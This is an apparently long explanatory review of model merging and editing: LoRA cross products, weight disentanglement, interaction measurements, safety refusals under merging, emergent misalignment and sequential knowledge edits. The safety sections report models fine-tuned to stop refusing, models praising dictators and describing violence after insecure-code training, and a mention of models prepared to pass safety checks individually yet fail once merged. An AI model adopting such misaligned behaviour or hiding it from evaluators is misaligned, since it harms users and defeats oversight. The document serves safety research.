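The extra 1 in the top row is B<sub>1</sub>A<sub>2</sub>, and the extra 1 in the bottom row is B<sub>2</sub>A<sub>1</sub>. Each product joins half of one adapter to half of the other, halves that were never trained together. If we treat the numbers in A and B as the weights, the interaction formula gives exactly these two products, which are the matrix version of v × u.

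*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026), a paper on adapters that different parties train on their own data, calls such products "chimeric". Pulici and colleagues note that merging the factors of N adapters creates N(N − 1) chimeric products, so 32 adapters produce 992 of them alongside the 32 products that someone trained.

Averaging the factors also weakens the trained products, as in the scaling mistake described earlier. If an engineer mixes the factors in proportions λ and 1 − λ, each cross product has a strength of λ(1 − λ), according to *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. In an equal mix, the cross products and the trained products all have a strength of ¼, so the same merge dilutes the edits and makes them interact.

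This makes it hard to tell which of them lowers performance. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* describes the cross products as noise and attributes the drop of more than 10% from merging factors to them. Pulici and colleagues point out that the merge had also scaled down the trained products. At equal scale, the cross products still lowered scores by about ten points on eight image tasks. But on the Wikipedia adapters, merging the factors did about as well as merging the products, or slightly better. That comparison is imperfect because Pulici and colleagues compressed the merged products to keep the adapter small, which loses some information.

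In PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, engineers choose between the methods by setting `combination_type` when they call `add_weighted_adapter()`, as Hugging Face's *Model merging* explains. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, the `linear` and `magnitude_prune` options work on A and B separately, while `svd` and `magnitude_prune_svd` work on the product BA. The first two options therefore create cross products.

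Another library creates cross products by default. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* gives the default as `linear`, which combines A and B separately. An engineer who wants to merge each adapter's product of A and B has to choose `lora_delta_w_svd`.

### When edits leave each other alone

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave a precise definition of edits that do not disturb one another. Let f(x; w) be the output of a network with weights w for input x, and let α and β be the strengths of the two edits. The network has weight disentanglement for these edits if

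> f(x; w + αs + βt) = f(x; w + αs) for inputs from the first task
>
> f(x; w + αs + βt) = f(x; w + βt) for inputs from the second task
>
> f(x; w + αs + βt) = f(x; w) for all other inputs

Each edit changes the output only for its own task, so the interaction is 0 for every input. On the first task, for instance, adding t changes nothing whether or not s is present. The definition also requires more than zero interaction. An edit that made every answer longer might not interact with other edits, but it would still break the definition by affecting their tasks. The last line matters for refusal because a disentangled merge would respond to harmful requests outside both tasks exactly as the base model does.

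Real networks satisfy the definition only approximately. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how closely by merging pairs of edits to CLIP and counting the images that the merged model classified differently from the model with only the relevant edit. They found few such images when the merged model was close to the base model, and more when both edits had strengths above 1. This helps explain why engineers usually get the best results with strengths below 1.

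This separation comes from the base model's original training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also fine-tuned networks that started from random weights. For the smallest network, the separately trained versions averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks. Adding all eight edits to the random starting weights gave 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%.

Some researchers had offered a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning moves a model so little that its output changes in proportion to its weights. All the entries of H would then be 0, and edits could not interact. To test this idea, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced CLIP with its linear approximation,

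> f<sub>lin</sub>(x; w + s) = f(x; w) + s·∇f(x; w)

where ∇f lists the slopes of the output. With the same edits, accuracy on single tasks fell well below that of the real network. When they added eight edits to the smallest CLIP model, the real network averaged 71.4% and the linear approximation 57.1%. CLIP was therefore not behaving linearly, even in merges that worked. This doesn't conflict with the second-order result, because curvature along each separate edit is not an interaction.

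They then tried linearized fine-tuning, which trains the linear approximation itself. Adding eight of these edits gave 76.5% accuracy on the smallest model, about five points better than ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was smaller on the largest model, from 85.1% to 88.5%. Linearized edits were also better for unlearning. Subtracting one from the smallest model cut accuracy on the unwanted task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for an ordinary edit, with almost the same accuracy on a control task.

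Even so, the smallest merged model kept only 85.4% of the separate linearized models' accuracy on their own tasks. The effects of linearized edits add up exactly, but an edit for traffic signs can still change the output for satellite photographs. A merged model can therefore lose accuracy without any interaction between the edits.

Later work has tried to limit each edit to its own task. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) trains only the parts of a network that relate different pieces of the input to each other. It also defines disentanglement as a property of a particular set of edits, so a result for one set may not hold after an engineer adds another edit. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) uses linearized fine-tuning with a penalty that discourages each edit from affecting other tasks, without needing those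 tasks' data.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) investigated why disentanglement occurs. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, they proved that edits do not affect each other's tasks if the tasks depend on separate internal features. For example, classifying cars and reading handwritten digits might use different columns of the same grid of weights. But they acknowledged that real tasks often share features, and their proof relies on the linear approximation that fitted CLIP poorly.

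### Staying close to the base model

Porrello, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning*, did not require the network to be linear. They applied the second-order approximation to the loss over all the tasks and assumed that the base model is at a minimum of that loss. The approximate loss is then bowl-shaped, which means that

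> ℒ(average model) ≤ average of the separate models' losses

For two edits averaged equally, the right-hand side exceeds the left by ⅛ (s − t)·H·(s − t), where H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Multiplying this out gives the interaction term s·H·t again. If the loss instead curves downward between the two models, the expression is negative and averaging is harmful, up to the limit that Song and Zheng give.

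The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it depends on every model's loss on every task. Suppose each of two models has a loss of 0.1 on its own task and 2.1 on the other. Each model's average loss over both tasks is 1.1, so the guarantee is only that the merged model's loss will be at most 1.1. To get a useful guarantee, engineers need edits that do little harm outside their own tasks.

Porrello and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training for moving weights away from their base values. The penalty was heavier for weights that mattered more to the model's predictions. They tested it on an image classifier that learned ten groups of 20 classes, one group at a time, with a separate edit for each group. After averaging the edits, they got these accuracies:

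| Training | Full fine-tuning | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 76.43% | 77.79% |
| Without the penalty | 8.61% | 50.17% |
| With the penalty on the last layer only | 76.00% | 77.33% |

With full fine-tuning, staying close to the base produced a working classifier, while without this the classifier was nearly useless. Most of the benefit came from the last layer, which turns internal features into class labels, so the result may not apply to models that write text. The assumption that the base model sits at the bottom of an exactly bowl-shaped loss surface is also an idealisation, because the combined model had a lower loss than the base.

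Another version of the method trains each edit to work as part of the average. With adapters, this raised accuracy slightly, to 79.93%. But keeping only the edits for selected groups of classes lowered accuracy on those groups by 6.68 points, whereas doing the same with separately trained edits raised it by 11.40 points. The edits trained to work together had come to depend on one another, so removing some made the rest work less well.

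The bowl argument doesn't cover every behaviour. A refusal score need not be at a minimum or maximum in the base model, and its curvature can have either sign. *DisTaC* (2025) expands an ordinary loss for two merged task vectors and finds that each edit's own term lowers the loss on its task, but even here the cross term can raise or lower it.

### How large the interactions are

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interactions between edits directly in language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, separately on several tasks and added the resulting edits in pairs. For each prompt, they used the base model and the two separately edited models to predict the merged model's probabilities for the next word or word fragment, then compared the prediction with the merged model's actual probabilities.

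They added the edits' effects in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This choice can change the result a good deal. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the base model gives one of them a probability of 1%. Each edit alone raises this to 10%. Adding the increases in probability predicts 19% for the combined model, but adding the increases in logits predicts 55%. If the combined model does give 55%, the interaction is 36 points when measured in probabilities and zero when measured in logits.

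Zhu and colleagues divided the size of the interaction by how far the merged model had moved from the base. On the small Qwen model, they found:

| Edits added | Interaction relative to total movement |
|---|---|
| Code and a random change of the same size | 0.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 2.5% |
| Code and safety | 8.5% |
| Code and code, from different training runs | 9.3% |

For small differences, the measure grows roughly with the square of the difference, so 8.5% means a discrepancy nearly 0.3 times the size of the movement itself. The high figure for two code edits fits the second-order formula, because when s and t point in similar directions, s·H·t also includes the curvature along the edit itself.

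The difference between the pairs also depended on the prompts and their format. On code prompts, the figure for code and safety was 6.0 points higher than for code and mathematics, but on mathematics prompts the gap was only 0.1 points. On public code prompts with no template, the gap was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 points when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction template used to train the edits, and rose to 12.5 points in a chat template not used in training. A developer who tested the merged models only in their training format would have seen almost no difference between the pairs.

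In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) traced this to how the measure works. The training template made the edits' separate effects about 13 times larger, while the interaction did not shrink. The ratio can therefore be low because the total change is large, even when the interaction is no smaller.

Zhu and colleagues had some success predicting which pairs would interact more. Before training edits for summarization and translation, they made eight predictions about which of two pairs would interact more, in comparisons that included these tasks, and all eight were correct. Simple measurements of the weights did not predict the results.

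A large interaction does not necessarily explain why a merge fails. Zhu applied the four-model formula to the numbers that pass between a network's layers and subtracted the interaction from them while the merged model ran. In merges whose performance had collapsed, this repaired none of the damage on the small model and at most 4% of it on a model with 7 billion weights. The damage came from the sum of the edits' separate effects on those numbers. As in the refusal example, two edits can ruin the final answer even when their internal effects are simply added together.

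Such failures seem to depend more on the choice of tasks than on the merging method. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found that losses depended strongly on the combination of tasks, while differences between methods were not statistically significant.

Zhou and Rodolà found a large interaction between two kinds of training that merging did not produce. They studied adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal numbers. The developers had trained one adapter on classification, one on questions about a model's instructions, and one on both tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà tested whether each adapter could extract a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, which none of the training had covered. The single-task adapters succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, while the jointly trained one succeeded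 23.7% of the time. Every merge of the two single-task adapters scored between 6.2% and 12.6%.

To find out what the merges lacked, they split the jointly trained edit into two parts. The first was the closest match that a weighted sum of the two single-task edits could give, and it scored 9.7% alone. The second was the remainder, which scored 0% alone. The full edit scored 23.7% and the base model scored 0% on these prompts, so the formula gives an interaction of 23.7 − 9.7 − 0 + 0 = 14 points between the parts. Joint training had found the remainder, which no reweighting of the separately trained edits could supply.

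## What happens to safety behaviour when models are merged?

In the best-known early warning, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that merging a misaligned language model with well-behaved ones can make the result unsafe. They gave the models a fixed set of prompts and used Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to classify the answers.

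If the bad model was already unsafe alone, a merge that it spoils has inherited its unsafe behaviour. To rule this out, researchers have to test each edit alone at the strength it had in the merge, which can differ from its released strength. One merge that Hammoud and colleagues studied combined a Mistral chat model with six other versions of Mistral. The hosting company Featherless's page about the merged model, *martyn/mistral-megamerge-dare-7b* (2023), gives the scale as 2.1. If the software multiplied each edit by that number, every edit was more than twice as strong in the merge as in its released model, and testing the seven released models would not show what the enlarged edits do alone.

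Later experiments complicated the picture. A bad ingredient often fades in a merge, and a well-behaved one can improve the others.

### Adding one edit to a model that refuses

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, measured how much a single edit changes refusal. They started with three chat models that already refused many harmful requests. They gave each model either a mathematics edit or an "uncensored" edit, the latter taken from a public version of the model with its refusals removed. Using four merging methods and five strengths from 0.2 to 1, they produced 120 merged models. They tested each one on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers flagged it.

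Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B to 17% and Mistral-7B to 48%. The uncensored edit raised the rate to as much as 61% on Qwen and 54% on Llama. The mathematics edit left refusal intact on both, and the rate fell to as low as 9% on Qwen and 7% on Llama. Ma and colleagues attributed most of this apparent improvement to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. On Mistral, both edits raised the rate to between 51% and 65%, and the mathematics edit did about as much damage as the uncensored one.

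Ma and colleagues concluded that any merge breaks down weak refusals, while strong ones survive a harmless edit. That is plausible, but only one of their three models had weak refusals. Even on Qwen, an edit trained on ordinary instructions raised the rate from 20% to 28%.

These experiments cannot show an interaction between edits, because each merge contained only one. Adding an edit to its base at full strength recreates the fine-tuned model, and adding it at lower strength gives a diluted version of that model. Having only one edit also helps explain why the four merging methods agreed to within 3.5 percentage points. TIES, for example, resolves conflicts between edits, which cannot arise when there is only one.

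In a further test on Qwen, Ma and colleagues used a model that someone else had fine-tuned to stop refusing. Alone, it gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests. Adding its edit at a strength of 0.6 gave 47%, close to the 46% predicted by a straight line between 20% and 63%. Another public model, described as having its refusals removed, gave harmful answers only 21% of the time, so it had almost no harmful behaviour to pass on. A developer who relied on that description without testing the model would have wrongly expected it to make a merged model much more harmful.

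HarmBench put each request to the models once, in fixed wording. The rates therefore leave out what happens when a user keeps trying.

### When the refusals are themselves an edit

Ma and colleagues used base models that already had refusal behaviour before the merge. A base model that only predicts text rarely refuses, and in that case the safety training is itself an edit that merging can dilute.

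*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports on merging each of two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its base model, the text-predicting model it was built from, in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell and levelled off near the base model's own score, at about 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. Each merge contained only one edit, and merging simply diluted it. The hazardous knowledge was already in the base model, so merging weakened only the safety training added later.

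The paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. The two tests are consistent with this, but the arithmetic does not guarantee it, because a merged model can score lower than both of the models it combines.

Dilution can also restore safety. Fine-tuning a chat model for a new job often weakens its refusals, even when the training examples are harmless. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) proposes averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning. This reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025), researchers mixed the edits behind medical and financial versions of Llama 3 with the edit that had made Llama 3 a safe chat model. The specialised models became much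 safer and lost little or none of their expertise.

In both cases the merged model was safer than the specialised model, which is a weaker result than being as safe as the original chat model. Neither result requires an interaction between the edits. If an edit damages refusal, applying it at reduced strength should usually do less damage, and mixing in a safety edit should restore some refusal.

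### The asymmetric collapse

Two edits merged at equal weight can survive to very different degrees. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two safety-related edits, and only one of the two abilities survived.

They made two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google. For the first, they used about 9,000 medical prompts from a data set called CARES, which grades requests on four levels of harm, and trained the model to name the level. For the second, they used about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that includes disguised harmful requests, and trained the model to refuse those. They merged the two versions with equal weights by four methods, then tested every model on the same three measures:

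| Model | Names the correct harm level | Refuses disguised harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading version | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal version | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged by SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged by DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

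The merged models kept almost all of the refusal behaviour but almost never graded the level of harm correctly. Guessing at random among four levels would score 25%, so scores below 1% suggest that those models usually gave no valid level. The test therefore cannot show whether a model no longer recognises degrees of harm or still recognises them but refuses to answer.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the direction of the loss to the size of the edits. In every layer, the refusal edit was four to five times as large as the grading edit, measured by the length of the vector of weight changes. It also came from about 29 times as many examples. The two edits were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other overall. But where one edit increased a weight and the other decreased it, TIES chose the refusal edit's direction 73.5% of the time.

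The size of an edit matters less directly in plain averaging, which halves both edits. The larger edit may have been strong enough that half of it still made the model refuse. SLERP gave nearly the same scores as averaging because the models' weights pointed in almost the same direction, and in that case the merging software falls back on a straight average.

To separate the size of the edit from the amount of data, Choudhary and colleagues trained a new refusal version on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The share of changes above 0.002 in the refusal edit fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. Grading accuracy should have recovered if size had caused the collapse, but it fell slightly with averaging and SLERP, to 10.5%, and stayed below 1% with TIES. It rose only with DARE with TIES, to 20.0%, and that merge's refusal rate fell to 29.2%, about the same as the base model's.

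The paper interprets this rerun as support for size as the immediate cause. That support comes mainly from one of the four methods, and the new refusal version was also weaker on its own, refusing 77.0% of the disguised requests instead of 88.0%. For a cleaner test, the paper suggests rescaling the original edits to the same length before merging them.

The study tested the base model and both ingredients on every measure, but it tested the ingredients at full strength, while averaging used each edit at half strength. With the full-strength scores, the additive prediction for grading is 77.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 77.5%, far above the 12.7% that the averaged model scored. The interaction formula requires the half-strength scores, which nobody has reported. If the grading edit alone scores about 12% at half strength, the collapse is dilution and the refusal edit had little to do with it, but if it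 scores 60%, the refusal edit must have interfered.

To find the damage inside the models, Choudhary and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of attention heads (the parts that relate different pieces of a text to one another) that each model needed for its task. The averaged model still needed 13 of the 30 heads that only the grading version had needed, and 14 of the 17 that only the refusal version had needed. Every merge kept about half or more of the grading version's essential heads, yet none could grade. The averaged model also needed eight heads that neither original had needed, which hints that merging rearranged some of the processing. The search finds one workable set of heads per model, and there may be many others, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

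All of this concerns one small model and one pair of edits merged in equal parts. A different ratio might have kept both abilities.

### Emergent misalignment

An edit can change a model's behaviour well beyond its intended purpose even before anyone merges it, as the bad-advice adapters did. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this side effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

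The most informative comparison used nearly identical flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

How often the misbehaviour appears depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

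Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code, which controls for the general degradation that any fine-tuning causes. GPT-4o again became misaligned, with the largest increase, 23.1 points, on a test of deception. Among the open models, only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both training runs.

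When a difference did appear, it could be stark. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training and found that misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This suggests that emergent misalignment is partly a result of training for too long.

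Smaller models need different training data to become misaligned. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on the original insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. The educational version of the code gave 4.5% to 8.0%, so the original contrast between the two did not appear. Training the same model on bad advice had a much stronger effect, with 27.7% of answers misaligned on a wider set of questions.

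Nadaf traced the spread to a pattern inside the model that existed before any fine-tuning. To find it, he had the model process the same text twice, once after describing a reckless speaker and once after describing a careful one, and recorded the difference in its internal numbers. Similar differences appeared for four unrelated subjects, including code. When he removed the shared pattern throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random pattern left them at 27.5%. Removing the shared pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have blocked bad behaviour in general and not just its spread. Still, the result suggests that a narrow edit can have broad effects because it strengthens something the base model already uses for many subjects.

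Other researchers are more sceptical. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the effect, but most of this apparent recovery vanished once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 training sets on eight kinds of bad behaviour. They found that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could behave very differently, and they warn that the usual tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability.

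The effect occurs in some models, but its rate varies. If a merged model that includes the insecure-code edit praises dictators, the merging may not be the cause. Testing that edit alone could have revealed the problem, as long as the test included questions about topics other than code.

### Merging models that share a fault

Nadaf's shared pattern may also explain a puzzling result from Zhou and Rodolà's merges of misaligned adapters. On Qwen2.5-14B, mixing the medical adapter equally with the financial adapter kept 95% of the broad misalignment, but mixing it equally with the harmless adapter kept almost none, even though the medical adapter had half its usual strength in both mixes.

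Zhou and Rodolà kept a random half of a misaligned adapter's changes and set the rest to zero, without adding a second adapter. Only 1% of the broad misalignment remained. Simple dilution therefore accounts for the result of the merge with the harmless adapter.

When two misaligned adapters are merged at half strength each, they probably push the model in the same direction and together act roughly like one adapter at full strength. Nadaf measured how three published bad-advice adapters shift the model's internal numbers and found an overlap of 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters. The misalignment is inherited in the ordinary sense, because each adapter causes it at full strength. But a developer who tested the medical adapter only at half strength would see almost none. As in the earlier refusal example, the final answers could then show a large interaction even though the internal effects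 only added up. The financial adapter faded more slowly than the medical one, so it alone may account for part of the 95%.

These results also show that one bad model does not always make the merged model bad. On Llama-3.1-8B, a 10% share of an adapter trained for document retrieval removed both the broad misalignment and the narrow bad advice when Zhou and Rodolà left that adapter at its original size. In their main experiments, they had scaled the second adapter to match the first, and removing the misalignment took a much larger share. As in the asymmetric collapse, an edit's stated proportion can be a poor guide to its influence.

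The merging method also mattered. With a 10% share of a harmless adapter on Qwen, weighted averaging kept 85% of the broad misalignment and TIES kept 48%. TIES also weakened the trained behaviour more, keeping 66% of the bad medical advice compared with 85% for averaging. This weakening makes TIES look safer here, but it would be a drawback if the behaviour at risk were refusal.

Nadaf came closer to a full test for interaction by adding four adapters, each trained on bad data from a different domain. He measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probability a model gave to prepared misaligned answers than the base model did. One adapter alone raised this score by roughly 118 units. If the four adapters' effects simply added up, the merged model's score would have risen by more than 400. It rose by 115.6, less than with three of the four adapters on their own.

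This is a large interaction, in the direction of less harm than the separate effects predict, probably because the score levels off quickly and adapters after the first add little. The score is also an imprecise measure of harm. Training on four harmless subjects raised it by 115.2, almost as much as merging four harmful adapters did, although the model trained on harmless data gave misaligned answers only 1% of the time.

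### What separates safe merges from unsafe ones

The strength of each edit explains much of the difference between these results, but edits respond differently to being weakened. As Ma and colleagues scaled down the edit that stopped Qwen from refusing, its effect shrank roughly in proportion. At half strength, broad misalignment from bad medical advice had nearly disappeared, while the large refusal edit on Gemma still worked almost fully. An engineer cannot predict these responses from the merge weights and has to measure them for each edit.

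The number of models matters partly because it affects the strength of each edit. In a plain average of ten fine-tuned models, each edit has a tenth of its original strength, so the effect of one bad edit may well disappear. But if only one of the ten edits produces refusals, it is weakened just as much. Adding edits at full strength avoids weakening them but lets their side effects accumulate. None of these experiments increased the number of models while holding each edit's strength fixed, so it is unclear whether larger merges are riskier for any other reason.

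The models in these later experiments shared a base, so a shared base cannot explain why some merges stayed safe and others did not. The merges differed in how much safety the base supplied. When Ma and colleagues added mathematics to Qwen and Llama chat models, the models kept refusing because the refusals were already in the base and the new edit did not remove them. In the merges with text-predicting models, the refusals were in the part that the researchers scaled down.

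None of these later experiments found an ordinary merge that failed a safety test its base and edits had all passed individually. Work cited by Ma and colleagues shows that models can be prepared to pass safety checks individually but fail once merged, though, like Doyle's veto, this has to be done deliberately.

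## What happens when several corrections are made to one model in turn?

When engineers correct a model repeatedly, they compute each new edit on a model that already contains the earlier ones, whereas merging combines finished edits. A correction can pass its test at first and stop working after later corrections. Most research on this concerns knowledge edits, which directly correct a single fact, such as the name of a country's president.

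### How a knowledge edit works

Much of the research builds on ROME, a method from 2022, and its successor MEMIT. Both begin by finding where to make the change, using a procedure called causal tracing. Engineers garble the subject of a prompt so that the model stops giving the right answer. They then restore the model's original internal numbers one place at a time and see which ones bring the answer back. These are often in the network's earlier feed-forward layers, which process each word fragment separately.

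Such a layer works like a store of keys and values, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain. Its first grid of weights produces a list of numbers, the key k. Its second grid, W, turns the key into another list, the value Wk, which later layers use to produce the answer. To change the answer to "The president of the United States is", engineers take three steps:

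1. Record the key that the layer produces at the end of the subject, here at "States".
2. Search for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, adjusting v little by little as in training.
3. Solve for a change Δ to the second grid that turns k into v and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

If K<sub>0</sub> is a grid of keys from ordinary text, ROME's third step is to

> minimise ‖ΔK<sub>0</sub>‖² subject to (W + Δ)k = v

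The solution is a column multiplied by a row, like an adapter of rank 1:

> Δ = (v − Wk) × k<sup>T</sup>C<sup>−1</sup> / (k<sup>T</sup>C<sup>−1</sup>k), where C = K<sub>0</sub>K<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup>

The column v − Wk is the difference between the required value and the current one. C measures how heavily ordinary keys use each direction, and its inverse steers the change towards directions they use little. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. It minimises a weighted sum of the errors on new and old keys, so the new facts no longer have to be exact.

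To see what can go wrong, suppose a layer W has two weights, both 0, and its value is a single number. Suppose also that ordinary keys use all directions equally, so C has no effect. Fact A has the key (1, 1) and should give 4. Fact B has the key (1, 0) and should give 6.

| Procedure | Final weights | Value for A (should be 4) | Value for B (should be 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A, then edit B | (6, 2) | 8 | 6 |
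| Edit B, then edit A | (5, −1) | 4 | 5 |
| Solve for both together | (6, −2) | 4 | 6 |

The fact edited last is correct, but that edit makes the earlier one wrong, even though some weights would satisfy both. The keys overlap, so editing one fact also changes the value stored for the other. This is an inherited effect, because editing B alone would also have moved A's value, from 0 to 6. Real keys contain thousands of numbers and usually overlap less, but a model may receive thousands of edits.

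### When two successful edits contradict each other

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested pairs of logically connected edits. In one case, the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The model should now complete "Jacques is the husband of" with Maurice, but it may still produce Marie.

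ROME attaches each new answer to the key for the edit's subject. The edit about Marie's husband attaches "Jacques" to the key for Marie. The edit about Jacques's wife attaches "Maurice" to the key for Jacques and leaves "Jacques" attached to Marie's key. The model therefore still gives Jacques as Marie's husband, which contradicts the newer fact.

On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME succeeded every time it made a single edit. When a second edit replaced the object of the same statement, it also cut the probability of the outdated fact by 94%. When the second edit stated the relation in reverse, as in the marriage case, it cut that probability by less than 0.1%. Plain fine-tuning cut it by 97% in the reversed case, so the failure comes from ROME, not from editing in general.

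This is the closest knowledge editing comes to the invented two-sentence bill, because the contradiction appears only when both edits are present. But each edit produces one half of the contradiction, and the edits don't have to interact inside the network to produce it. The engineer has asked for edits whose consequences conflict, and ROME has no step for working out those consequences.

In another case, the first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. A third fact, that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's, connects the two. ROME's edits to GPT-J cut the probability of such connecting facts by 81%, even though the edits did not target them.

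Reversing an edit with a second edit does not necessarily restore the original model either. Li and colleagues changed facts and then edited them back. In their example, the model was afterwards less able to answer "Where was Joe Biden born?" with either Scranton or America. They reduced the problem by including several correct answers in the second edit. *OneEdit* (2024) describes a system that stores the weight changes from earlier edits and checks each proposed fact against a database of linked facts before editing.

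### How damage accumulates

Edits can also damage one another when their subjects are unrelated. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-J and a smaller model with four random sets of 1,000 false statements, one statement at a time. No subject appeared twice in a set, which rules out the simplest contradictions.

With ROME, the decline had two phases. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits, changed its answers about related subjects and did worse on ordinary language tasks. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget nearly everything that earlier edits had taught it and fail at all the language tasks. Gupta and colleagues call this a "disabling edit". Disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values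 as normal edits did.

The slow phase is accumulated damage, but the sudden phase may have little to do with accumulation. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that a single ROME edit to a fresh copy was enough to collapse each of three models. It counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity exceeded 1,000, meaning that it predicted ordinary text about as badly as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely words each time. The sudden collapse would then be an effect inherited from one edit, and testing that edit alone might have revealed it.

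Part of the cause was a fault in ROME's implementation, which computed its keys inconsistently. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used a repaired version, so their results show how much damage remains without that fault. They also scored the edits more strictly than earlier researchers. The usual test supplies the correct beginning of the answer at every step, so a model that should say "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" is given "Wilhelm" before it has to produce "Conrad". The test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. One edited model correctly said that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st" but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd", an error the usual test would have missed.

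When Yang and colleagues let models write freely and had another model judge the whole answer, average success on single edits of Llama-2-7b fell to 38.5%, compared with the roughly 96% that the usual tests give. They then made 1,000 edits in sequence. On Llama-3-8b, the success rates were:

| Method | Each edit on a fresh copy | 1,000 edits in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, repaired | 69.1% | 0.1% |
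| MEMIT | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning one part of the model | 56.0% | 22.9% |

The sequence used a smaller and possibly harder set of questions, but that can hardly explain a fall from 69.1% to 0.1%. Fine-tuning kept more of the new facts, but the resulting model scored only 0.4% on unrelated questions. In a smaller experiment with MEMIT, Yang and colleagues retested every earlier batch after each new batch of 20 edits. Success on the first batch fell quickly as more batches were added, and later batches were less successful even right after they were made.

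### How many edits models now tolerate

By 2026, researchers had made up to two million edits to one model and found that it still gave most of the new answers. They had tested the model's other abilities only after far fewer edits.

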